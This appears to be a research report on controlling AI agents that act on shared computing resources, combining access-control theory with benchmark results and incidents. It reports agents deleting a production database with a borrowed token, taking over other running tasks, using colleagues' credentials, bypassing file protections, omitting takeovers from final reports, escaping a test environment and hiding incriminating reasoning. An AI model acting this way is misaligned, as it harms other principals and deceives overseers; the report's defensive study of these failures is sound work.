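# Limiting what an AI agent can do to resources that several principals share

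## Agents, principals and shared resources

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools that let it read and write files, query databases, start and stop programs, and send messages. Companies and research groups run agents on computer systems that many people share, so an agent working for one team can change things that other teams rely on. Most methods for limiting agents descend from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource, which developed around the time-sharing machines of the 1960s and 1970s. According to Zhou and Zhang (2026) in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, agents pose a new difficulty because the user states a goal, the agent chooses the operations as it learns more, and two ways of reaching the same goal can involve quite different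 resources.

A *principal* is a person, team or organisation with its own stake in a resource, on whose behalf an agent may act. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) used the term for any entity that receives authorisations and is therefore accountable. Some recent work, including Microsoft's 2026 guidance on agent identity and *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), counts the agent itself as a principal. That suits an audit log, which has to attribute each action to somebody. This report excludes agents because it is concerned with those who lose something when a database disappears, and an agent loses nothing.

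A *shared resource* is anything an agent can change that more than one principal depends on, such as a disk, a database table, a queue or a budget. A *permission* is what the technical system will let the agent do. An *assignment* is what someone has asked and authorised it to do, which is usually less. An action is *unilateral* if the agent can complete it without anyone else taking part.

### Two arrangements

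An agent often answers to a single principal but works on things that others also use. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents, describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents can both edit the same repository. Alice's agent starts fixing a bug in how login tokens expire, which involves two files, while Bob's agent reorganises the login code in those two files and a third. The changes may conflict when merged, one agent may silently overwrite the other's work, or the merged code may look plausible but contradict itself. If both agents answered to one principal, that principal could decide what to do. Alice and Bob each have authority over only their own agent, so they need an agreement, a policy fixed in advance or an arbiter whom both accept. Even if Bob had no agent, Alice's could damage his work while he was asleep.

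In the other arrangement, several principals instruct one agent. For example, a chief executive tells a company's assistant to halt a project and an engineer tells it to continue. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the agent's problem as choosing the action *a* that maximises Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*), where *Uᵢ* is the value of the action to user *i* and *wᵢ* is a priority weight set by someone outside the model. Hard rules on precedence and access limit which actions the agent may choose. They argue that language models are poorly prepared for this because training data normally contain one "user" role, and software that serves several people tends to combine their messages under that role. The arrangement is nonetheless ordinary. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models already names three kinds of principal: the company, the operators who build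 products on the model, and the end users.

An agent with only one principal may never hear from the people it is about to harm, whereas an agent with several principals at least receives their conflicting instructions.

### Three groups on one platform

Suppose three research groups, A, B and C, share a data platform. Its storage volume holds 100 terabytes and cannot grow. A's files take up 34 terabytes, B's 38 and C's 24, which leaves 4 free. All three groups add rows to one results table and read each other's rows. Each group also has a nightly job that processes the group's files and appends the output to the table. Each job needs up to 1 terabyte of free space for temporary files while it runs.

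Group A now has a new 10-terabyte dataset and asks its agent to make room for it. The agent holds a platform-wide maintenance role. An administrator granted the role in the spring so that the agent could clean up after a failed backup, and nobody has narrowed it since. The agent could harmlessly delete 11 terabytes of A's own intermediate results, which A can recompute. But B's directory also contains 12 terabytes that nobody has opened for eight months. These files look abandoned, although they are the only copy of the raw measurements behind a paper that B has under review.

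A's agent could harm B or C in at least five ways:

- It deletes B's old measurements.
- It overwrites C's latest rows in the results table with an older, more compact copy.
- It stops C's nightly job in order to clear the job's temporary files.
- It deletes just 6 terabytes of A's own files, loads the dataset and leaves the volume full, so that B's and C's jobs fail that night.
- It changes access rights, for example by taking away C's right to write to the volume so that the space stays free.

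Computer scientists had identified most of this list half a century ago. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) included destroying or modifying data and degrading service among the ways one user can harm another, and gave filling the disk as an example of degrading service. *ClashBench* (2026) is a set of 268 test cases in which an agent's new task conflicts with an *incumbent*, a task already running. It sorts the conflicts by cause: state that can be silently replaced, explicit locks, clashing names, capacity that slows down under load, and quotas that run out. By its definition, sharing a resource is not in itself a conflict. The three nightly jobs coexist without conflict, but the new 10-terabyte dataset conflicts with the existing files because 96 of the 100 terabytes are already in use.

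Software that involves no AI can also damage resources that several principals share. In December 2021 a maintenance script at Kyoto University deleted about 34 million files (about 77 terabytes) belonging to 14 research groups, and four of the groups could not restore their files from backups, according to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University* (2022). The script was meant to delete old log files. The Stack reported that after a faulty update from the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, it deleted almost every file older than ten days.

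### The platform as an access matrix

Lampson also supplied the standard way to write down who can do what. In his *access matrix* each row stands for a domain, meaning a context with its own set of powers, and each column for an object that needs protection. A cell lists the kinds of access that the row has to the column. For the platform, leaving out its administrators, the matrix looks like this ("write" includes deletion, and "allocate" means taking up free space):

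| | A's files | B's files | C's files | Free space | Results table | A's job | B's job | C's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | owner, read, write | read | read | allocate | read, append | start, stop | – | – |
| Group B | read | owner, read, write | read | allocate | read, append | – | start, stop | – |
| Group C | read | read | owner, read, write | allocate | read, append | – | – | start, stop |
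| A's agent | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | allocate | owner, read, write | start, stop | start, stop | start, stop |

"Owner" is the most powerful entry because it lets its holder change the matrix. Under Lampson's rules, an owner can give any domain any access to the object. He left open whether an owner may also take access away, but noted that most systems allow it. He also attached a copy flag to each entry to control whether its holder may pass that access on. Without such flags, a buggy program could give away access to everything it touches.

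The agent's row grants many more permissions than the row of Group A, the group it works for. For example, the agent can delete Group B's measurements, which Group A itself cannot do. Reducing the agent's row to match Group A's would prevent four of the five harms. The agent could still fill the disk, because Group A is also entitled to allocate free space.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

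Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them recur in nearly everything written about agents. One, *least privilege*, means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job needs. It mainly limits the damage from an accident or mistake.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off the requirement that their coding agents ask before running commands. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued commands to delete entire tables from production systems. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing, but no control in place would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. The account is anonymised and comes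 from a security vendor, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is. It recommends applying least privilege through read-only access to production by default, temporary wider access when a task requires it, and separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a production database.

*Complete mediation* means checking authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included access during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are most tempted to make exceptions. Checking one route to an effect achieves little if another route stays open. For example, the coding agent OpenCode has a Plan mode that stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editor, but the agent can still edit them through the command shell. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could produce exactly the same outcomes in Plan mode as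 in the ordinary Build mode.

On the data platform, a check on the "delete file" tool would miss an agent that shortens the retention period and lets the nightly clean-up delete the files. Zhou and Zhang see this as a general difficulty with agents, since a single action can affect other tools, other agents and outside services. The platform therefore has to run the check where files are deleted, whatever triggered the deletion.

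### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with permissions it holds for good reason. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operating system let it write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

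The user had no right to write to the billing file. The compiler did, but for another purpose, and it could not specify which of its two sources of authority it was using for which file. Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the same directory held other sensitive files, and more would be added. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Finding the error would have meant re-examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

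Let **R** be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a deputy is confused when it acts on a request because (agent, target) ∈ **R**, even though (user, target) ∉ **R**. In the platform's matrix, this condition holds wherever the agent's row has an entry and Group A's has none. If a member of A asks the agent to delete the old measurements, and the directory turns out to be B's, the deletion succeeds.

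Language models make the old problem harder. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) looks at services that store data for many customers. The caller normally names the customer, the service checks that the caller's credential covers that customer, and a filter limits the request to that customer's data. When an agent's credential covers several customers, the check passes even if the agent names the wrong one. The agent can't be relied on to notice the mistake, because a model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. A stray note in B's directory reading "obsolete, safe to remove" could be enough to make the agent delete the directory. *The Stochastic Deputy* concludes that a security argument may not assume that the model acts correctly, and that the model must not have the dangerous authority. Even a good model that errs once in ten thousand deletions can't guarantee that B's data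 is safe.

### Why permissions are wider than assignments

Organisations rarely apply the obvious fix of giving an agent exactly the permissions its assignment needs, because permissions belong to roles, which change slowly, while assignments belong to tasks, which change by the hour. For example, the account that runs a company's software builds can cancel any job in the project, even when today's ticket concerns only one. Before testing whether competing agents keep to their assignments, Kanchi (2026) defines two sets in *Permitted but Unauthorized*: *P*, the actions that the platform permits, and *D*, the part of *P* that the assignment covers. The danger lies in *P* \ *D*, the actions that the agent can take but nobody asked for. Among people, review and convention discourage such actions. An engineer who restarts another team's service unasked has caused an incident, even if the software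 allowed it.

Agents' roles also tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent read access, decide it should also fix the problems it finds, grant broader access than they intended, and move on. Broad administrator roles granted to unblock a pilot project remain in place after the pilot ends.

Assignments are seldom written out in full, so Salomon and colleagues propose reconstructing them from instructions, tickets and policies. They accept that this evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave the matter unknown, in which case someone should check. The instruction "Make room for the new dataset" supports deleting A's intermediate results but leaves unknown whether the agent may delete B's measurements. An agent may also have the technical power to stop C's job, but that doesn't settle whether A's dataset should take precedence over it. *LeaseGuard*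 (2026), a proposed system for protecting running tasks from agents, relies on this distinction between technical power and precedence.

Kanchi's claim that least privilege for each task is not achievable at scale now looks too strong. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) took written task descriptions from an invented company and weighted 15 permissions by risk. Restricting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure of an agent that holds all 15. Adding a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs raised the figure to 84.4%. An agent's tasks arrive as text that software can use in this way, which was never true of people's tasks.

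However, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost a permission they needed, exceeding the limit of 10 that Noyan had set beforehand, and the 84.4% includes those mistaken removals as gains. Many of the remaining errors came from permissions too coarse to separate a safe use from a dangerous one. Group A's request has the same problem. The agent needs permission to delete files to make room, and if the platform grants that permission for the whole volume, even a perfectly chosen set of permissions lets the agent delete B's measurements.

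### The aim

The mechanisms that follow therefore share the limited aim of letting the agent do useful work without causing any other principal a lasting loss through its action alone. A loss is not lasting if someone can undo it in time, as when B restores a deleted directory the next morning. The agent is also not acting alone if B has agreed that the old measurements can be deleted. Unwanted reading, which Lampson also counted as a harm, is a separate subject with its own methods. Because the agent must do useful work, the simplest solution, giving it an empty row in the matrix, is excluded. On the platform, success means that A's 10 terabytes are in place, that B and C still have their files, their rows and their access rights, and that all three jobs have enough free space to run that night.

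## How often agents damage what others depend on

A single incident can show how an agent destroys something other people rely on, but not how often this happens. Tests measure the rate under conditions their designers chose.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that those businesses were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, has confirmed the central facts.

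The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, Railway's unit of disk storage. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to Railway. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's servers carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, whose backups belonged to the same volume and were deleted with it. All this took nine seconds, and the newest other backup that Crane could find was three months old.

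The next morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. None of them had instructed the agent or could stop it.

Accounts of the incident differ on two points. The first is whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not, so every token carried full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace or project, or to one environment within a project, and third-party applications could get more detailed permissions. Crane's token covered his entire account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page had not made the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less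 than they seem to, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes for a customer's own use limit *where* a token works, and he mentions none that limits *what* it can do there. A token for managing the production system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that system's database.

PocketOS got its data back, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Railway keeps a further set of backups at another site in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane's post had described a restart from the three-month-old backup, with large gaps, and Techzine accordingly reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the recent months.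 Those accounts were out of date within a day.

The data loss therefore lasted about two days, but PocketOS had no reason to expect to get the data back. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, and news reports repeated the word. It is better to treat the reply as ordinary model output, because a language model composes an explanation when asked, from the conversation so far, and an apology reciting the rules would be likely whatever had led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker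 says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. Crane did check the rules cited in the reply and found that they matched Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, so the agent deleted the data despite having a written rule against destructive commands.

### Takeovers of running tasks

*ClashBench* measures how often agents disrupt a task that is already running, which is the failure LeaseGuard aims to prevent. One of its examples resembles Group A's problem. An agent that has to install a software package finds the disk full and empties the Downloads folder, deleting a large file that another agent has just downloaded.

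The task requested of the agent conflicts with the incumbent's use of a resource when *c*₁ + *c*₂ > *c*, where *c*₁ is the capacity the incumbent holds, *c*₂ is the capacity the task needs and *c* is the total. On the data platform, the two conflict because 96 + 10 > 100. A lock or a network port has no such numbers, so a conflict over one means that two claims to it cannot both be met.

The benchmark's designers wanted to be sure that the incumbent, and not some fault in the test, was what stood in the agent's way. They ran every case and kept it only if it passed four checks:

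- The requested task succeeds when the resource is free.
- The incumbent starts, stays healthy and demonstrably occupies the resource.
- The same requested task then fails, stalls or falls below its required performance.
- It succeeds again once the incumbent lets go.

The 268 remaining cases cover 55 types of resource. Most are technical, such as database locks and graphics memory, but 20 come from daily life and concern things like meeting rooms and family cars.

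Seventeen models took the test in three *harnesses* (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), which are the programs that give a model its tools and run its working loop. Not every model ran in every harness, so there were 30 settings in all. Every agent was technically able to stop the incumbent, and its actions took effect without anyone's approval. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the incumbent failed a health check afterwards, which counts as a completed takeover. A language model also read the record of each run and judged that the agent had deliberately interfered with the incumbent in 57.1% of runs. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 98% of them. The interference figure is higher than the takeover figure mainly because an agent can interfere but fail to dislodge the incumbent or to finish its own task.

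The results depended heavily on the kind of conflict:

| Cause of conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Completed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that a newcomer can silently replace | Configuration file | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Explicit lock or reservation | Database write lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Clashing names | Network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Capacity that slows down under load | Processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |
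| Quota that runs out | Disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| All cases | | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Agents interfered least where both tasks could keep running, even if poorly. For locks, there were slightly more takeovers than cases of deliberate interference, because an incumbent can also break without the agent intending it. Group A's problem falls in the row for quotas, where nearly half of the runs ended with the incumbent broken.

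Takeovers were least frequent with Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code (25.2% of runs) and most frequent with Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness (61.2%). More capable models were not reliably more restrained. In Claude Code, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B interfered less often than Qwen3.8-Max (61.4% against 70.2%). It also completed fewer takeovers (41.0%), no doubt partly because a weak model more often fails at the requested task. The harness mattered too. Claude Code and OpenCode had almost the same overall rate of interference for the models they shared, but the same model, given the same case in both, made a different decision 17.9% of the time.

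Failure to notice the conflict explains only part of this. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the rest. In some records, an agent noticed the incumbent but misjudged it. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to start a training job, found another model's server holding the graphics memory, described it as intentionally idle and shut it down. GLM-5.3 replaced an audio file that it called a stale placeholder while a live recorder was still writing to it. These are selected examples, and *ClashBench* does not count how often agents reason this way. An agent could easily make the same mistake with Group B's measurements, which have not been opened for eight months.

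The user often doesn't learn what happened. Among takeovers in which the agent had interfered deliberately, 31.9% ended with a final message that reported success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. *ClashBench* labels this deceptive concealment, but the measurement can't establish deception, because the judge checked only for an omission from the final message and ignored anything the agent had mentioned earlier. The omission can still harm the other principals. If Group A's agent deletes Group B's files and reports only that the dataset is in place, nobody in Group A knows to warn Group B, which may find out too late to recover the files.

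The researchers also tested two extra instructions. One told the agent that it was in a shared container and should avoid affecting existing work, and the other told it that it was authorised to stop local processes if necessary. The protective instruction lowered deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points and takeovers by 5.9, while the permissive one raised them by 7.7 and 6.1. Neither made much difference to how often agents noticed the conflict, so the instructions seem to have changed what agents did about it. Takeovers still occurred in 38.2% of runs with the protective instruction.

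*ClashBench* rightly concludes that prompting shifts behaviour without providing a reliable boundary, but the average combines very different responses. In the cases of exhausted quotas, the protective sentence cut deliberate interference by Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code from 18% to 1%, and by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 56% to 19%. The rate for GLM-5.3 in Claude Code went from 58% to 59%. Most cases ran only once in each condition, so the individual figures are less precise than the averages, but differences of this size are unlikely to be noise. An instruction is easy to add and can help a good deal with some models, but group B has no way of knowing whether A's agent runs on one of them.

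### Acting beyond the assignment

An agent can also exceed its assignment when no other task is blocking it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built the benchmark AuthorizationBench to measure this. Each task has an *authorisation contract* (*I*, *C*, *O*), where *I* is the principal's instruction, *C* is a set of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is a set of actions outside the authorisation. A run counts as overstepping if the agent performs any action in *O*, whether or not it also satisfies a criterion in *C*.

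In one task, a user asks the agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and it oversteps if it posts on the forum through the user's account. In a recorded run, it reported the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum through that account.

The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorisation from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They turned these into executable tasks and produced 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, which makes 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The test environment never blocked the forbidden action and always left a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user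 replied only when the agent asked something.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%), and completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across the 24 configurations.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%), such as a vague instruction or a permitted route with more steps than the forbidden one, than under prompt injection (17.6%), in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Prompt injection still gets much of the attention in agent security. The data platform has both of the ordinary pressures above, since Group A's request is vague and deleting one large old directory is less work than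 sorting through A's intermediate results.

More reasoning made no difference overall, with oversteps in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate did change for two of the four models, falling from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rising from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both changes remain statistically significant after correction for testing four models. Reasoning effort can therefore matter, but an operator can't assume that increasing it will keep an agent within its assignment.

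Asking the principal looks more promising. Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those, against 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and field of application, the odds of overstepping were 0.60 times as high when the agent had asked (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75). This association may not be causal, because the agents chose whether to ask, and whatever leads an agent to ask in a given situation may also lead it to hold back. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after the first overstep, too late for an answer to prevent it. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always replied, however often it was asked, and always refused forbidden actions. An experiment that required some agents to ask and left others alone would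 show more clearly whether asking reduces overstepping.

An agent that tells the user about a conflict may still act without asking. In 65.6% of the *ClashBench* runs where the agent reported the conflict to the user, it interfered before the user had made a decision. It stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4% of those runs.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, for 720 combinations of task and agent. In 175 of these combinations (24.3%), the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. If every run had independently carried the overall 19.2% chance of an overstep, we would expect this in about 47% of combinations. The rate for these 30 tasks may have differed somewhat from the overall rate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that oversteps cluster, with some agents repeatedly overstepping on some tasks and rarely on others.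 A trial run of Group A's clean-up without an overstep would then be decent evidence of how the agent will handle that clean-up, but poor evidence of how it will handle its next assignment.

### What the rates measure

It would be wrong to read either headline figure as the share of an agent's working day that goes badly. Every *ClashBench* case contains a conflict, because the designers put one there. The rate at which tasks damage an incumbent is roughly

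P(damage) = P(conflict) × P(takeover | conflict),

and the benchmark estimates only the last factor. Suppose that one task in 200 ran into a genuine conflict. A takeover rate of 44.5% would then mean damage in about one task in 450. *ClashBench* itself asks readers to treat it as a stress test and not as an estimate of how frequent incidents are.

Both benchmarks also deliberately leave out the controls that a careful operator would install, because an environment that blocked the forbidden action would test the controls rather than the agent. The rates therefore show how often agents attempt or carry out forbidden actions when nothing outside the model restrains them. They are useful for deciding whether to add controls, but they don't describe a system that already has them.

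AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is the rate at which agents exceeded their assignment, which includes more than damage to other principals. Of the oversteps it found, 36.6% came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, and many of the actions affect only the user. However, the benchmark counts only the actions that each contract lists in advance, so it misses any overstep that its designers did not foresee.

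Tests that stay closer to ordinary work find less overreach, at least on average. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from public repositories, cut each one off partway through, and had a second model play the user and the tools for the rest of the session. A judge comparing transcripts found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. The three models tested, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had average scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale of overreach from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten runs scored 1.

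One of their three situations closely resembles the PocketOS incident. The agent has to upload its code, the service rejects its credential, and a nearby file contains a named colleague's valid credential. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 runs out of 100, depending on the model. That is far below the *ClashBench* figures but still notable for signing in as someone else, and an agent with broad access to a developer's machine may come across many such files. The situation mattered much more than the model, and the rate of the behaviour in question ranged from 1% to 94% across the three situations and three models.

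The wording of the principal's instructions can change the figures just as much. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents received harmless but incomplete instructions for operating software systems. In between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed something it should not have, acted more broadly or destructively than the user intended, or both. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that even in file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs.

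Group A could therefore lower the risk by naming the 11 terabytes of intermediate results in its request and ruling out everything else. How much this would help again depends on the model. In another of Lim and Neo's situations, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. When the project's instructions expressly prohibited getting around the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in some runs.

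### Newer models

The OpenAI models in both large benchmarks are no newer than GPT-5.6, and the Anthropic model in both is Claude Sonnet 5. Both companies have since released stronger models, which have much better results.

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the company's production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In OpenAI's evaluation of computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra, according to Tenten, a site for developers.

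Anthropic's models have also improved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of the company's safety reports, covers tests in which a model took over a coding session already under way. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, acted destructively in 40 to 48% of these tests, compared with 18 to 25% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. The still newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with a peer's work in 100 runs of Kanchi's study.

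After these gains, the *ClashBench* average no longer fairly describes the best available agents, but the gains are less complete than the zeros suggest. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no failures in 100 independent runs. OpenAI's largest improvement came on a test modelled on an incident it already knew about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, which is a good result but still far from zero. Capable models also increasingly recognise artificial tests and adjust their behaviour, which is why Lim and Neo started from real sessions. The remaining failures may also be harder to catch, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written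 reasoning.

Group A chooses the model, the harness and the wording of the request, and it can change any of them without telling Groups B and C, perhaps to save money. The safety of B's measurements therefore depends on the least careful agent that any group connects to the platform. B and C can't control which model A chooses, but the three groups can agree on what the platform will let any agent do.

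## Working out what an agent can do alone

B and C need to know what A's agent can do now, and what it could become able to do later, before they can agree on limits for it. The access matrix shows only current permissions, and people change permissions all the time. Suppose the administrators remove the agent's write access to B's files by cutting its row back to match Group A's. B will want to be sure that the agent can't regain that access.

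### Whether an agent can gain new rights

Computer scientists call this the *safety question*: starting from a given access matrix, can a participant ever obtain a right that it lacks now? Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave the question an exact form. They took a matrix like Lampson's and added a fixed set of *commands* for changing it. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a short list of primitive operations, of which there are six: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject (a participant that can act), and creating or destroying an object. For example, an owner shares a file with this command:

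if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file).

A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. The starting matrix is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, ends in a leak. Many leaks are harmless, such as when an owner shares a file, so the analyst first removes from the matrix the participants whom everyone trusts not to give the right away. On the platform these would be the administrators and B itself. If the owner's sharing command were the only way to add rights, write access to B's files would be safe, because nobody left in the matrix owns them. It would not be safe if the platform also had a command that gave the maintenance role to any agent reporting a failed backup.

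With two commands, anyone can work out the answer by hand. But Harrison and colleagues proved that the general question is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and starting matrix.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. An access matrix can imitate the machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject holds a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell, and the subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that stands for the machine's state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the old symbol and state, deletes them and enters the new ones.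 If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so no algorithm can answer the safety question in every case either.

An analyst may still be able to prove that one particular platform is safe. Much of the difficulty comes from commands that create things. Without them the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so its hardest cases probably take exponential time. Real computers can hold only a limited number of objects, which also makes the question decidable, but not easy. The question is also decidable if every command performs a single primitive operation, but such a system can't create a file and record its owner in one command, and Harrison and colleagues considered it unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman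 Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is.

### Take-grant

The *take-grant* model gives up flexibility in exchange for quick answers. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, drew subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Subjects can change the drawing in only four ways:

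- Take: if *x* has a take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* holds.
- Grant: if *x* has a grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
- Create: *x* can add a new point and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: *x* can give up rights that it holds.

If every point is a subject and all of them cooperate, a subject can obtain a right exactly when another subject holds it and a chain of take and grant arrows connects the two. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. For example, if *x* can grant rights to *y* but can't take from it, *x* can create a new object, give *y* a grant right over that object, and take whatever rights *y* puts there. The conditions are longer when some points are passive objects, but software can still check them in time proportional to the size of the drawing.

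Subjects may not all cooperate, so Snyder also worked out the smallest number that must act for a right to move, called *conspiracy*. Suppose a passive maintenance account holds write access to B's files. If A's agent can take rights from the account, it can get that access alone. Suppose instead that an administrator holds the access and can grant rights only to a shared folder, and that the agent can take rights from the folder. Two participants must then act, because the administrator has to put the right in the folder before the agent can take it. Once the right is there, only the agent needs to act. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database could likewise act alone, because Crane's token was already in a file it could read.

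Take-grant is too coarse for most real platforms. Anyone who can take from an account can take everything it holds, so the model can't represent an account that shares its read access but keeps its right to delete. Policy languages for AI agents involve the same trade-off between what they can express and how well their policies can be analyzed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that once a language includes two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it forbids anything. A more restricted language keeps that question decidable and can still express useful rules, such as a cap on what an agent sends to each recipient.

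### Counting who has to take part

B cares less about rights than about whether its measurements disappear, whichever permission or tool makes that happen. The method that Chen and colleagues call AuthorityLens therefore starts from results. It fixes a list of *outcomes* and asks which *participants* can bring each one about. Participants include human users, agents, and models that review an agent's requests. (Chen and colleagues call all of them "Principals".)

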